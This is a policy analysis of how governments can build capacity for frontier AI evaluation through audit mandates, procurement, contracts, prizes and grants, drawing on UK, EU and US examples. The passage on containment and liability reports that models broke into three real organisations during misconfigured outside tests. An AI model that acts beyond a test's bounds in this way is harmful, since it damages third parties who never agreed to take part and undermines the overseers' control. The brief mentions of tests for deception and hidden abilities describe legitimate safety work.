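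An evaluator that hired staff in 2022 expecting thousands of bias audits would have had far less work than it planned for. The Illinois law should do better on coverage, since revenue and computing power are much easier to establish than whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision, and the state has only a few companies to watch. The comparison is less encouraging on enforcement, because only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, and the office's staff will need to recognise a poor audit as well as a missing one.

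Lawmakers and researchers disagree about how companies respond to such duties. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent testing that developers do only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York City's experience fits O'Shaughnessy's warning better, but the city's law was also weak in the ways Bauer-Kahan would want to avoid.

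### Europe's device rules ran short of inspectors

The EU's Medical Device Regulation had the opposite problem. Before a manufacturer can sell a higher-risk device in the EU, a "notified body" must certify it. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that governments designate and manufacturers pay. After a scandal over faulty breast implants, the 2017 regulation tightened the rules for devices and made every notified body apply for designation again under stricter criteria. Certificates issued under the old rules were to expire by May 2024.

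In January 2023 the European Commission proposed giving manufacturers more time to replace their old medical device certificates. Almost 22,800 of these had been due to expire between 2022 and May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months. By October 2022, manufacturers had applied for 8,120 new certificates and notified bodies had issued 1,990. At that pace, the notified bodies expected to have issued around 7,000 by May 2024. Some old devices would have left the market anyway, but the gap was large enough to threaten hospitals' supplies. The EU moved the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

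At the time of the proposal, only 36 notified bodies had been designated, and another 26 applications were in progress. Part of the shortage came from slow designation and late applications by many manufacturers, and more money for inspectors would not have solved these paperwork problems.

Frontier AI has perhaps ten developers, compared with thousands of device manufacturers, so a queue on this scale is unlikely. But the postponement gave more time to manufacturers that had delayed, and organisations that had hired early to meet the deadline had to wait longer for some of the work. The same could easily happen in AI, and evaluators that expect governments to postpone deadlines when capacity is short have less reason to build it.

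### What a rushed mandate buys

A shortage of strictly licensed inspectors causes queues, but where a law is vague about who may do the work, a shortage is more likely to lead to poor audits, which are harder to notice. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, as Kalkar and colleagues note, but it names no body to approve them. Plenty of firms will say they meet these requirements, so Illinois will probably never run out of willing auditors.

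If only 20 qualified evaluators exist when the hypothetical law covering ten developers takes effect, they can supply 880 person-weeks a year. They could spread that time over all 20 assessments, giving each 44 person-weeks instead of the intended 80, or complete 11 properly and leave nine to unqualified firms. In both cases, the state would receive 20 reports on time and official figures would show full compliance.

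Poor audits can be worse than none if people rely on them. A court may give weight to a careless audit under SB 813, and a hospital may stop doing its own checks on a model that has passed one. Poor audits also make it harder for good evaluators to grow. A developer that can satisfy the law with a $200,000 audit has no legal reason to pay $1 million for one, so an evaluator that invested in better methods will struggle to recover the cost.

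A credible duty raises the prices evaluators can charge, which helps to some extent by drawing in new firms and persuading some researchers to leave the developers. Illinois has left about 18 months between signing the law and the first audits. That should be enough for a consulting firm to prepare a compliance audit, but it is short for building a group that can test models for deception. Small nonprofits also can't readily borrow against fees that Congress might abolish.

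### When a mandate removes the case for support

Public money for an evaluation that the law already requires is almost entirely deadweight, since the developer would have to buy it anyway. The subsidy should therefore end once the law defines the work clearly, gives the evaluator access, applies to companies that can afford the evaluation, and has an enforcer that checks the quality of the reports. Illinois may come close to meeting these conditions for compliance audits. LegiScan's summary of the bill before signing, *IL SB0315* (2026), says it sets requirements for auditors' access and for publication of the results.

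Even with a mandate, developers will buy the tests that the law names and have little reason to fund a better method that their competitors could also use. There is still a case for public spending on shared test methods, and it is stronger if the law makes many evaluators depend on them. The regulator also needs its own technical staff. In New York, a few competent people checking employers' claims would probably have done more to increase demand for audits than any grant to auditors.

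Public support should start before the legal duty takes effect where evaluators need years to build skills and nobody else will finance them in the meantime. In the example with 20 evaluators, preparing the missing 16 for a year would cost $4.8 million, at $300,000 each. That is cheap compared with a regime in which assessments are left half-finished, but the spending still has to pass the additionality test. Accenture can pay for its own recruits because it expects to sell their time. A small group that takes no developer money may not be able to, so the government could reasonably help it prepare, with an end date tied to the first mandatory fees.

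California will publish criteria for evaluators in 2027, before any duty to use them exists, and can then see how many qualify. That order is roughly right, if the legislature follows through. A sensible law would start with the few largest developers and one assessment a year, stagger the assessment dates, and expand only as the number of competent evaluators grows. It should also tie any delay to a published count of those evaluators, so that developers can't get more time just by failing to find one.

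## How a government can act as a customer

A government can create demand for evaluations by buying them itself, without waiting for a mandate. It can ask questions that developers would rather avoid, and it loses no sales if the answer is unfavourable. But it still has to get the model from the developer and decide which work its own staff should do.

### What to keep in-house

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who carries out audits in nine high-risk fields, mostly in the United States, including civil aviation, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It splits an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies do more of this work where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive or compliance is expensive to check. In aviation, officials are heavily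 involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

Where these concerns are weaker, efficiency matters more, and the work can go to whoever already has the staff, expertise and access. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public staff take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that involve examining a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle governance and security audits, as well as "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. As a rough estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work.

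The study describes who audits but doesn't measure how well they do it. An industry might have public inspectors because of an old scandal, even if private ones would have done just as well. The criteria are still a sensible way to sort tasks.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, apply similar criteria to the writing of tests. A government first asks who is capable, which depends on expertise, money, security clearance and access to the model. Among those, it then asks who would be quick and independent, and whether officials could detect a bad test. The answers can differ even within one field:

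| Test | Who should develop it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, with deep access to the model | Government staff | It may need classified information |
| Whether a model helps people towards such weapons using unclassified information | Several funded outsiders, and perhaps developers under a mandate | Few people have the skills, but they need no clearance |
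| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, tested from outside | Several funded outsiders, and perhaps developers under a mandate | Expertise exists inside and outside government |

Some contributors work for Apollo Research or SecureBio, which could win government contracts, and one works for the UK AI Security Institute. Their examples don't obviously favour either side.

British security agencies already choose between doing AI assurance themselves and hiring outside help. Karner and colleagues found that intelligence organisations built their own assurance teams because they had the skills and the outside market barely existed. Defence has fewer specialists, and several interviewees called outside help critical. One interviewee wanted the government to set the criteria and pass marks, contractors to test against them, and the government to validate the results.

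That division suits frontier evaluation too. Outsiders can collect much of the evidence, but the government should keep enough technical staff to decide what to ask and assess the answers. Otherwise, like any other buyer, it will struggle to judge the quality of evaluations, and it will depend on its suppliers to tell it what to buy next. The European Commission (2026) has advertised for technology specialists to work on supervising and enforcing the AI Act in its AI Office, although it also buys outside evaluations.

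### Choosing the form of purchase

The simplest purchase is a single test or review. It suits a question that a department needs to answer once, and the department can easily change supplier afterwards. But arranging the purchase may take months, while a developer may offer only a few days of access to an unreleased model.

A retained team can start testing as soon as it has access to an AI model. Suppose a test takes six evaluators ten weeks, and a department can buy each test separately for £300,000 (all figures are invented). Keeping the six on a retainer costs £900,000 a year and provides up to four tests. Compared with buying tests separately, the retainer costs the same if the department needs three tests a year, £300,000 less if it needs four, and £600,000 more if it needs only one. A retained team tends to repeat its own methods, so the department should occasionally hire a different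 team.

Under a framework agreement, several suppliers accept common terms in advance. A department then places orders with them as needed, and can ask them to compete for each one. Britain also uses a more open version, the dynamic purchasing system, which new suppliers can join at any time. Open entry matters in a young market because a closed list drawn up in 2024 could have excluded evaluators founded in 2025.

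The UK AI Security Institute used such a system to find a partner for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy. It received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). This kind of work can evidently attract competition, though the number of bids doesn't show how many bidders could test a frontier model well.

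The institute gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. Under a common scoring formula, the cheapest bidder gets all 20 price marks and one that charges twice as much gets 10. The expensive bidder can make up the difference if the panel rates its quality about 14 points higher out of 100. But if the panel can't tell good evaluators from bad, it will give them all similar quality marks, and price will decide the contract despite its low weight. Putting technical staff on the panel therefore helps more than raising the weight for quality. They could also give each bidder a model with a planted flaw and see who finds it.

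A government can also make firms that sell it AI bring independent evidence, so that suppliers do the buying. This can reach far more products than a department could test itself. (A prize, or a promise to buy a test that doesn't exist yet, is closer to investment.)

### What governments have bought

Under its 2025 agreement with Scale AI, the US AI Safety Institute mostly lent its name and bought little, if anything. The two organisations planned to write tests together in subjects like mathematics, reasoning and coding. FedScoop reported that developers could then take the tests with Scale AI and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI's announcement gave no contract value. The arrangement opened testing to smaller developers, but it let any developer keep a bad result private.

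The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later bought biological evaluations from SecureBio. SecureBio (2026) describes this as its first major government contract of this kind and its work for the European Commission as the second.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender is the clearest example of a government buying frontier AI evaluations. Five of its six lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. The tender notice asks suppliers for risk models, new tests, regular briefings and complex evaluations on demand. This combines a retained team with individual tests, so the Commission can order work on a risk that nobody foresaw when it wrote the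 contract.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9.08 million when the Commission announced its plans. By July 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the procurement site licitatia.ro, gave the value as €9.33 million. The Commission may pay a different amount.

A consortium led by FAR.AI won the CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* valued the lot at €1.8 million before the award. Over three years, that is €600,000 a year for six organisations. If they shared it equally, each would get about €100,000 a year, which might pay for roughly one specialist. The contract gives them useful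 work and a public client, but it is too small to support a group of METR's size.

Timing could also be a problem. Suppliers had until 25 August 2025 to bid, and FAR.AI announced its win in February 2026. The sociotechnical lot, led by the consultancy Technopolis Group, runs until the end of 2028. By then, the suppliers will be working under terms written more than three years earlier, which is a long time in this field. The on-demand work should help if the Commission has the staff to identify what it needs.

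The UK AI Security Institute has bought in smaller and more varied pieces:

| Work | Supplier | Value | How the institute chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluation and advice, February to April 2024 | Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | £293,151 | Direct award |
| Running a fund for outside evaluations, October 2024 to March 2025 | Smarter Society | £2.3m | Order through a purchasing system |
| Study of threats to AI safeguards, November 2024 to March 2025 | Faculty | £298,630 | Tender |
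| Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations, from July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | £5m | Order through a purchasing system, with 18 bids |
| Review of the institute's own risk assessment methods | SaferAI | £63,543 | One bid |

The Pattern Labs contract began at £195,434, and an amendment two months later extended it and raised its value by half, according to DSIT (2024). No other supplier had a chance to offer to do the extra work, though the work may have been useful. A direct award is easier to defend when a new institute needs results within weeks than when it is extending existing work.

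The institute wanted the Smarter Society contract to "massively increase" the number of dangerous-capability tests it could run. It hired an administrator to manage the fund, which can be quicker than awarding dozens of small contracts. But the notice from DSIT (2025) names only the administrator, so the public can't tell from it who wrote the tests or what each cost. The notice is also dated October 2025, six months after the contract ended.

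Another £950,000 contract, listed by AISI, buys parts of evaluations in chemistry and biology. The supplier writes questions and marking schemes, recruits experts to provide human scores for comparison, and has experts grade the answers. AISI keeps control of the programme and gives detailed guidance on each part. This is probably the easiest kind of evaluation work to buy well, because government staff can inspect the questions before using them.

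Some of the institute's other purchases relate to AI risk but are not model evaluations. For example, DSIT is paying £348,959 for ways to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). A £150,000 penetration-testing contract listed by DSIT covers up to 20 applications a year, as needed. Counting these contracts would overstate how much support reaches evaluators.

### Access, time and publication

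A contract between a government and an evaluator doesn't bind the developer. The Commission has an advantage because the AI Act lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and ask for restrictions on their availability. A government without such powers should get the developer's written agreement before it commits to paying for a full test. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would also let officials see the terms developers offer.

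The agreement should state which model versions, records and staff the evaluator can access, for how long, and what happens if access is late. An evaluator that has reserved six people for ten weeks still has to pay them while they wait. The government could pay a modest standby fee and extend the deadline, so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose between taking a loss and rushing the report.

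Governments also create time pressure with short contracts. The contracts with Smarter Society and Faculty each lasted less than six months and ended on 31 March, the last day of the government's financial year. Karner and colleagues list short contracts among the reasons suppliers hesitate to develop assurance services, since a project may not continue past its pilot. A two-year contract with a break clause after the first year would let an evaluator hire staff while still allowing the government to end the contract early.

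A government and its auditor need to agree on a rule for publication before anyone knows the result. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children. The system scored 3.9 million children, and Eticas found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and nobody has released it. A separate audit of a national job-matching algorithm also remains unpublished. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, which predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, and published it with Eticas in 2021. Eticas sells audits and has an interest in more of them, but what happened to its own reports is good evidence that publicly funded audits aren't always published.

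A government may want to suppress a finding because it has already bought the AI system or promised to use it, so its contract with the evaluator should set a publication date, a short list of permitted redactions, and a deadline for requesting them. Hazardous details, such as a working method for producing a pathogen, should stay secret, but the evaluator should still be able to publish that it found a serious problem and whether anyone fixed it.

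### Conflicts of interest and ownership

Governments can require bidders to disclose their clients, funders and free computing credits, and bar them from evaluating any developer that pays them. This is more practical than banning evaluators with any developer income, which would leave few suppliers. The rule should also cover subcontractors, since a bidder may be a consortium. FAR.AI's, for example, combines six organisations with different clients.

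A government's contract with an evaluator should also cover changes of ownership. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) records a contract for Faculty to help the institute understand threats to AI safeguards. Faculty is now part of Accenture, which Anthropic pays for evaluation. The public contract ended before the sale, so this isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But a similar sale during a contract could let a company paid by a developer see the government's tests.

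The Commission asked for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", which should keep the test questions out of developers' training data. But if the same rule covered the software and general methods, it would stop other evaluators from using work that the public had paid for. It could also deter good suppliers. Karner and colleagues note that a small start-up may be unable to accept a project if it can't keep the rights to a tool it develops.

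Ownership can depend on the type of work. The government can own the secret test questions and answers, while the evaluator keeps its general methods and can sell services based on them. Publicly funded testing software can be free for everyone. However ownership is divided, the government needs a permanent right to run and change the tests, or it will have to return to the same supplier every time a new model appears.

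### Containment and liability

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during misconfigured outside tests, its models had broken into three real organisations that had not agreed to take part. A government that buys tests of dangerous abilities could end up funding a similar accident, so the contract has to cover containment (keeping the model and its actions inside the test) and who pays for the damage if it fails.

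One named organisation should be responsible for the test environment, because a vague duty to take reasonable care is not enough when three organisations each assume that another has checked. A separate team should check the environment before the test begins. Either the evaluator or the developer should be able to stop a run without asking the other. The contract should also specify whom they must warn, and how soon, if the model reaches something outside the test.

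Making the evaluator liable won't ensure enough care by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator has £1 million in reserves and runs a test with a 1% chance of causing £50 million of damage. A £100,000 precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by £250,000. But the evaluator can't lose more than its £1 million, so the precaution would save it only £5,000 on average. The government should therefore require the precaution in the contract and pay for it.

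Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments might temporarily take on liability for outside evaluators, because uncertainty about liability can push evaluators into exploitative contracts. This is reasonable for losses above what an evaluator can insure, as long as the evaluator followed the agreed procedures. If the government also covered reckless work, evaluators would have less reason to be careful, and taxpayers would pay for the damage.

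### What happened when governments made suppliers prove their security

A government can create demand for evaluations without a subsidy by requiring its suppliers to buy them. In the earlier invented example, an evaluation cost £1 million and was worth £0.6 million to the developer. If a government contract required that evaluation, the developer would gain from buying it as long as the contract's profit was above £0.4 million. A developer that also feared £5 million of damage from publication would need a profit above £5.4 million. The rule works best when the government is an important customer, and it doesn't cover models that the government doesn't buy.

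The cost of meeting security rules can vary. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five basic protections, such as installing updates and controlling who can log in. Since October 2014 the government has required it for many central government contracts that involve personal data or certain IT services. A company fills in a questionnaire, an assessor marks it, and the certificate costs a few hundred pounds. A more demanding version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on tests.

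Cyber Essentials is cheap enough to avoid the long queues of more demanding programmes. The government reports that organisations with the certificate make 92% fewer insurance claims, but careful companies are more likely to get certified, so the certificate probably caused only part of the difference. Use beyond government contracts remains low. About 3% of businesses in the government's 2024 survey said they followed the scheme.

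FedRAMP, the American security programme for cloud services, requires much more. A cloud company normally pays an accredited private assessor to examine its service, and officials then review the evidence. Other agencies can reuse the result, so the whole assessment need not be repeated for every sale. But in 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Companies had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them, and both companies and agencies complained of slow responses.

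FedRAMP had authorised only a few hundred services by the end of 2024, 13 years after it began. Having officials review the assessors' work gives some protection against a lenient assessor, but it also slowed the process. The programme began a major overhaul in 2025 that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. AI evaluators could also automate some routine checks, but they can't yet automate judgements about whether a model would deceive its users.

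The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how large the assessment burden can be when a strict rule covers many suppliers. The department used to rely mainly on contractors' own statements about their security, and in 2019 its inspector general found that many weren't applying the required protections consistently. Under CMMC, private assessors check companies that handle certain sensitive information. The department estimated that about 76,600 companies would need this assessment every three years, and that each cycle would cost a small company roughly $105,000, excluding the cost of fixing what the assessors find.

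Roughly 80 assessment organisations were authorised when the requirement began to appear in contracts in November 2025. To assess every affected company once every three years, each would need to complete about 320 assessments a year. The queue should be shorter than that figure implies, because the department is phasing in the rule and more assessors will enter. But the department first announced CMMC in 2019, and the wider requirement for outside assessments was not due until November 2026, so companies that prepared early had to wait years for the benefit.

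Adding assessors doesn't help if they do poor work. In January 2025 the department's inspector general found that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising assessment organisations. A government that needs hundreds of assessors quickly will be tempted to approve weak ones.

An AI procurement rule should start with a few high-risk uses, such as medical triage or policing, and require less evidence for simple products. Suppose a small company makes £40,000 profit on £200,000 of annual software sales to the government. A £100,000 assessment would use up two and a half years of that profit, so the company would probably stop bidding and leave the market to larger firms. Departments can reduce the cost by accepting one report for each version of a product, with a shorter check for each new setting.

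Development banks and foundations could impose the same condition on the AI projects they fund. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that no major funder of important AI systems in the Global South does so, and they counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments there in a decade. They explain this by saying that evaluation capacity follows funded demand, which is plausible, but experience with CMMC suggests that capacity may lag demand by several years.

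### How public contracts change an evaluator's independence

Suppose an evaluator earns £4 million a year (these figures are invented too), and £2.4 million of it, or 60%, comes from one developer. A £2 million public contract would raise the evaluator's income to £6 million and cut the developer's share to 40%. If the developer then stopped buying, the evaluator would still have £3.6 million, instead of £1.6 million without the contract.

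The evaluator gains less independence than these percentages suggest, because the developer still pays it £2.4 million. If the evaluator hired new people for the public work, losing the developer as a client would still threaten the jobs of everyone who worked on the developer's models. The evaluator is safer if staff can move between clients, or if public income lets it refuse some of the developer's work. Dropping £1 million of that work would cut the developer's share of its income to 28%.

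Public money can also make an evaluator dependent on the government instead of a developer. To cut the developer's share of the evaluator's income to 25% without dropping any work, the government would have to provide £5.6 million. It would then supply 58% of that income. The evaluator might go easy on a system that ministers wanted to buy, and a budget cut could force the evaluator to close. Contracts from several governments would be safer than a large contract from one, and SecureBio's American and European contracts are a small step in that direction.

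Governments can become dependent as well. Karner and colleagues found that police organisations worry about becoming locked in to certain technology companies. Because their work is sensitive, they can't describe their needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted firms. DSIT recorded a single bid for the £63,543 review of the UK institute's methods, which is a mild sign of the same problem. A department should worry more if nobody else can run its tests, or if contracts keep growing without competition. It can give part of the work to a second team, even if that costs more, and help new suppliers get security clearance before it needs them.

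DSIT awarded the largest of these British contracts without competition. It gives the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, £10.5 million over four years to develop better ways of testing AI and support private assurance firms (*Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The department said that competition was absent for technical reasons and that there was no reasonable alternative. That may be true of measurement science, where the laboratory has rare expertise, but it is less likely for every test the centre might develop.

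The centre's listed targets include at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. It could meet both without producing a test that anyone uses. Before ordering a test, a department should name the decision the result could change, such as whether to buy a product or ask a developer to fix a safeguard. A year later, it should check whether anyone used the result, and stop paying for tests whose results nobody used.

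## Grants, prizes and public investment

A purchase contract suits work that the government can describe and a supplier can already do. Many useful tests of AI don't exist yet, and someone has to fund attempts to build them, some of which will fail. A government can fund the attempt with a grant, or pay only for success with a prize or a promise to buy the result. It can also take shares in the company doing the work, or give it computing time. These instruments differ mainly in who loses money when a project fails.

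### Who pays when a project fails

Suppose a team wants to build a tool that detects abilities a model is hiding. The project has a one-in-four chance of success and costs £2 million, all spent before anyone knows whether the tool works (all figures are invented). With grants, the government would spend £8 million on four such projects and get one working tool on average. With a prize, the team risks its own £2 million for a one-in-four chance of winning, so it would break even on average with a prize of £8 million and would need a larger one to make entering worthwhile.

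| Instrument | Government pays if the project fails | Government pays if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of £2m | £2m | £2m |
| Prize of £8m | Nothing | £8m |
| Promise to buy 20 licences at £400,000 | Nothing | £8m, and it receives the licences |
| £2m for a fifth of the company | £2m | £2m, and it owns a fifth of a successful company |
| Computing time worth £2m | £2m in kind | £2m in kind |

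The grant and the £8 million prize cost the government the same per success. The prize works better when officials can't tell strong teams from weak ones. A team with only a one-in-twenty chance of success might still persuade officials to give it a £2 million grant, but it would expect to win £0.4 million on average from the prize, so it would not enter.

Competition increases the prize that teams need to break even. If four equally good teams enter and only one can win, there is a 68% chance that at least one succeeds, so each team has about a 17% chance of winning and the prize must be £11.7 million. Each team also needs £2 million up front, which rules out a nonprofit with £1 million in reserves. If investors want 20% a year and the work takes two years, even a team without rivals needs a prize of about £11.5 million.

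Paying in stages can be much cheaper. Suppose the same project consists of a £0.5 million prototype with an even chance of working, followed by £1.5 million of development that also has an even chance. A government that stops after a failed prototype spends £1.25 million per project on average, or £5 million per success instead of £8 million. To stop in time, it needs staff who can recognise a failed prototype.

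An advance purchase promise commits the government to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a specification. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion promise to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suitable vaccines were already close to the market, so the promise mainly encouraged manufacturers to build capacity, and it is weaker evidence about whether a promise can start early research. A specification for an AI test could also be out of date by the time somebody meets it.

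In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes that the US government match the type of funding to a technology's maturity, with small, fast grants for fundamental research and purchase commitments for work with clear technical milestones. Most methods for evaluating frontier models are still at the fundamental research stage, which favours grants.

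### Results that a prize can reward

A prize needs a result that judges can check. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew what the systems should find. In the final in August 2025, the systems found more than three quarters of the planted flaws, along with some real flaws that were already in the code.

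DARPA also dealt with the problem of teams that can't afford to enter. Of the $29.5 million it offered, it gave $7 million to seven small companies at the start, $14 million to seven finalists halfway through, and $8.5 million to the top three teams at the end. It therefore paid most of the money before the final result, as in a staged grant.

Prizes for evaluations have been much smaller. SafeBench, a competition run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks, with a top prize of $50,000. One winner was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that the British and American government institutes have used to test frontier models. But $50,000 would buy at most one of the unpublished software flaws that EquiStamp needed for its harder hacking test. Prizes of this size reward researchers who already have funding, and some of the winning benchmarks would probably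 have appeared anyway.

The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published a far larger proposal by Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways. They want the AI Security Institute to spend £10 million of its budget on seed grants for early-stage assurance technology. The government would then put an initial £50 million into payments that depend on results, such as prizes, milestone payments and commitments to buy. Private donors would contribute too, for example by adding £500,000 to a £1 million prize. The kind of payment for each technology would be chosen after a study of its technical and commercial barriers.

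Their example is a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer prove a fact about its model, such as that its training data contained no sensitive information, without showing anyone the model or the data. This suits a prize because experts can test a proposed technique by trying to break it. A working technique would also remove one reason developers give for refusing access, though they could still refuse to use it.

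At the odds in the example above, a £10 million prize would justify spending £2.5 million on a lone attempt, or £1.7 million by each of four rival teams. The £50 million would cover five such prizes, which seems a lot to commit to rewarding results when few evaluation problems have such a clear test of success. For example, a prize for showing that a model never deceives its developer would go to whoever best persuaded the judges. The £10 million for one prize could instead fund 50 early projects at £200,000 each, and officials could use them to learn which problems are ready for a prize.

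### What happened to the £11 million assurance fund

In September 2025 the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI systems. It said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026.

The UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund seems not to have opened an application round by December 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a policy database entry that an analyst updated on 28 July, lists research, pilot projects and prototypes among the things the fund will support, but mentions no application round or winner.

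Most of the £11 million fund appears to have gone to the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which received a £10.5 million contract without competition. IT Pro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the fund, and NPL calls it a "cornerstone". If the whole contract counts against the fund, £0.5 million is left for other recipients. DSIT puts the contract at £12.6 million including VAT, more than the entire fund.

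A national measurement institute may be a good place to develop shared test methods. But a firm that prepared an application after the 2025 announcement has had nothing to apply for, and the government has chosen a single supplier instead of holding what sounded like a competition of ideas. The centre has also started slowly. Its contract began in April 2026, and in September it was still asking the public for evidence on which testing problems to address first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The consultation is sensible, but it would have been more useful before the government settled on a supplier and performance targets.

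Some grants may still come through the centre. Its contract includes helping industry develop and validate new assurance products, and NPL's event notice *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions future funding opportunities.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, an older and smaller scheme, fits evaluators better. The fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, according to the technology news site DIGIT. That is enough for at least 25 projects. Researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply, and DSIT promised to prioritise work that would not happen without the grant. A grant of this size might pay for two researchers for a year, but it can't sustain an evaluation team.

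### Benchmark grants that favour products

Innovate UK, the government's business innovation agency, offered at least £4.5 million in 2026 through *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* for projects that build benchmarks and the data behind them. Each project had to cost between £500,000 and £750,000, last no more than a year, and concern either health or advanced materials. Tests for deception, hacking or weapons knowledge were therefore eligible only if they fit one of those fields.

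The rules required recipients to share the risk. A small company could claim up to 70% of its costs and a large one up to 50%. Every project had to be a collaboration, so a small company might carry £400,000 of the costs of a £750,000 project. It would then receive at most £280,000 and have to find at least £120,000 itself. Having to contribute discourages companies from proposing work they don't believe in, but it also discourages work that mostly benefits other people, where the case for public money is strongest.

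Nonprofits could take part in projects but not lead them. Research organisations doing non-commercial work could together account for at most 20% of a project's costs, or £150,000 on the largest projects. Applicants also had to estimate the size of their market and explain how they would defend their product against competitors, which would have been hard for an evaluator that planned to give its test away.

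Each project had to publish an open benchmark dataset, while the full dataset could stay under a commercial licence. The open datasets let outsiders check and reuse the work. But published questions soon lose their value, and the one-year grant includes nothing to replace them.

Innovate UK told applicants to expect about a 10% chance of success. If an application costs £20,000 in staff time (an invented figure), applicants together spend about £200,000 for each grant awarded. Small evaluators can least afford this expense. Asking for a two-page first application, and full proposals only from a shortlist, would waste less of their time.

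Britain also has a £1 million prize for AI agents, described in Innovate UK's *The Agentic AI Pioneers Prize*. It rewards agents that help with design in manufacturing, health and the creative industries, so its purpose is to spread the use of AI. Evaluators could benefit only indirectly, if the winning companies pay for tests.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

The largest British scheme is the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, launched on 16 April 2026 to build up British AI companies. DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes it as acting "like a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state behind it". The fund combines equity investment with computing time, grants, fast visas and government contracts. Its equity investments are typically between £1 million and £10 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches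 AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

On paper, evaluators are eligible for the Sovereign AI Fund. A minister told the House of Lords that "trust, integrity and assurance" is one of the fund's five main priorities, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*. When a peer asked how the government helps AI safety start-ups, the answer began with the same fund, as Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026) records.

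None of the nine companies that received early support from the UK government's new sovereign fund is mainly an evaluator. The first three to receive investment were Callosum, which makes different kinds of computer chip work together; Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company; and Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing new learning algorithms (Global Government Forum, *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*, 2026). Six more start-ups received computing time, in fields such as biology, simulation and national security.

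Its contracts have followed the same pattern so far. The fund runs a £180 million programme that pays companies to develop AI for public bodies and lets them keep the intellectual property. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, the first two winners, announced on 2 December, were the defence company Arondite and Doubleword, which makes AI computing cheaper. Doubleword had already received computing time in April. A later contest looks more promising for evaluators because one of its four challenges concerns managing the risks of AI agents, according to Woollacott (2026), *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*. The contest also offers payment in advance, which helps small firms that can't wait to be paid.

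The fund's grants for shared assets come closer to what a nonprofit evaluator could use. According to the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, they range from £1 million to £9 million and initially cover AI datasets and automated laboratories. The first round had only £9 million in total, but the fund hopes to spend up to £160 million over four years. Charities may lead applications, and assurance is one of the listed subjects.

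A project with no commercial use can receive all of its eligible costs, while a commercial one ordinarily receives up to half. That limit rises to 70% if, among other conditions, the project would not proceed with less. A set of test questions might count as a dataset, but the full-cost grants require broad, open access, which would spoil a test that has to stay secret. The scheme also excludes ordinary running costs, and an evaluator's largest running cost is its testers' salaries.

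### What computing time is worth

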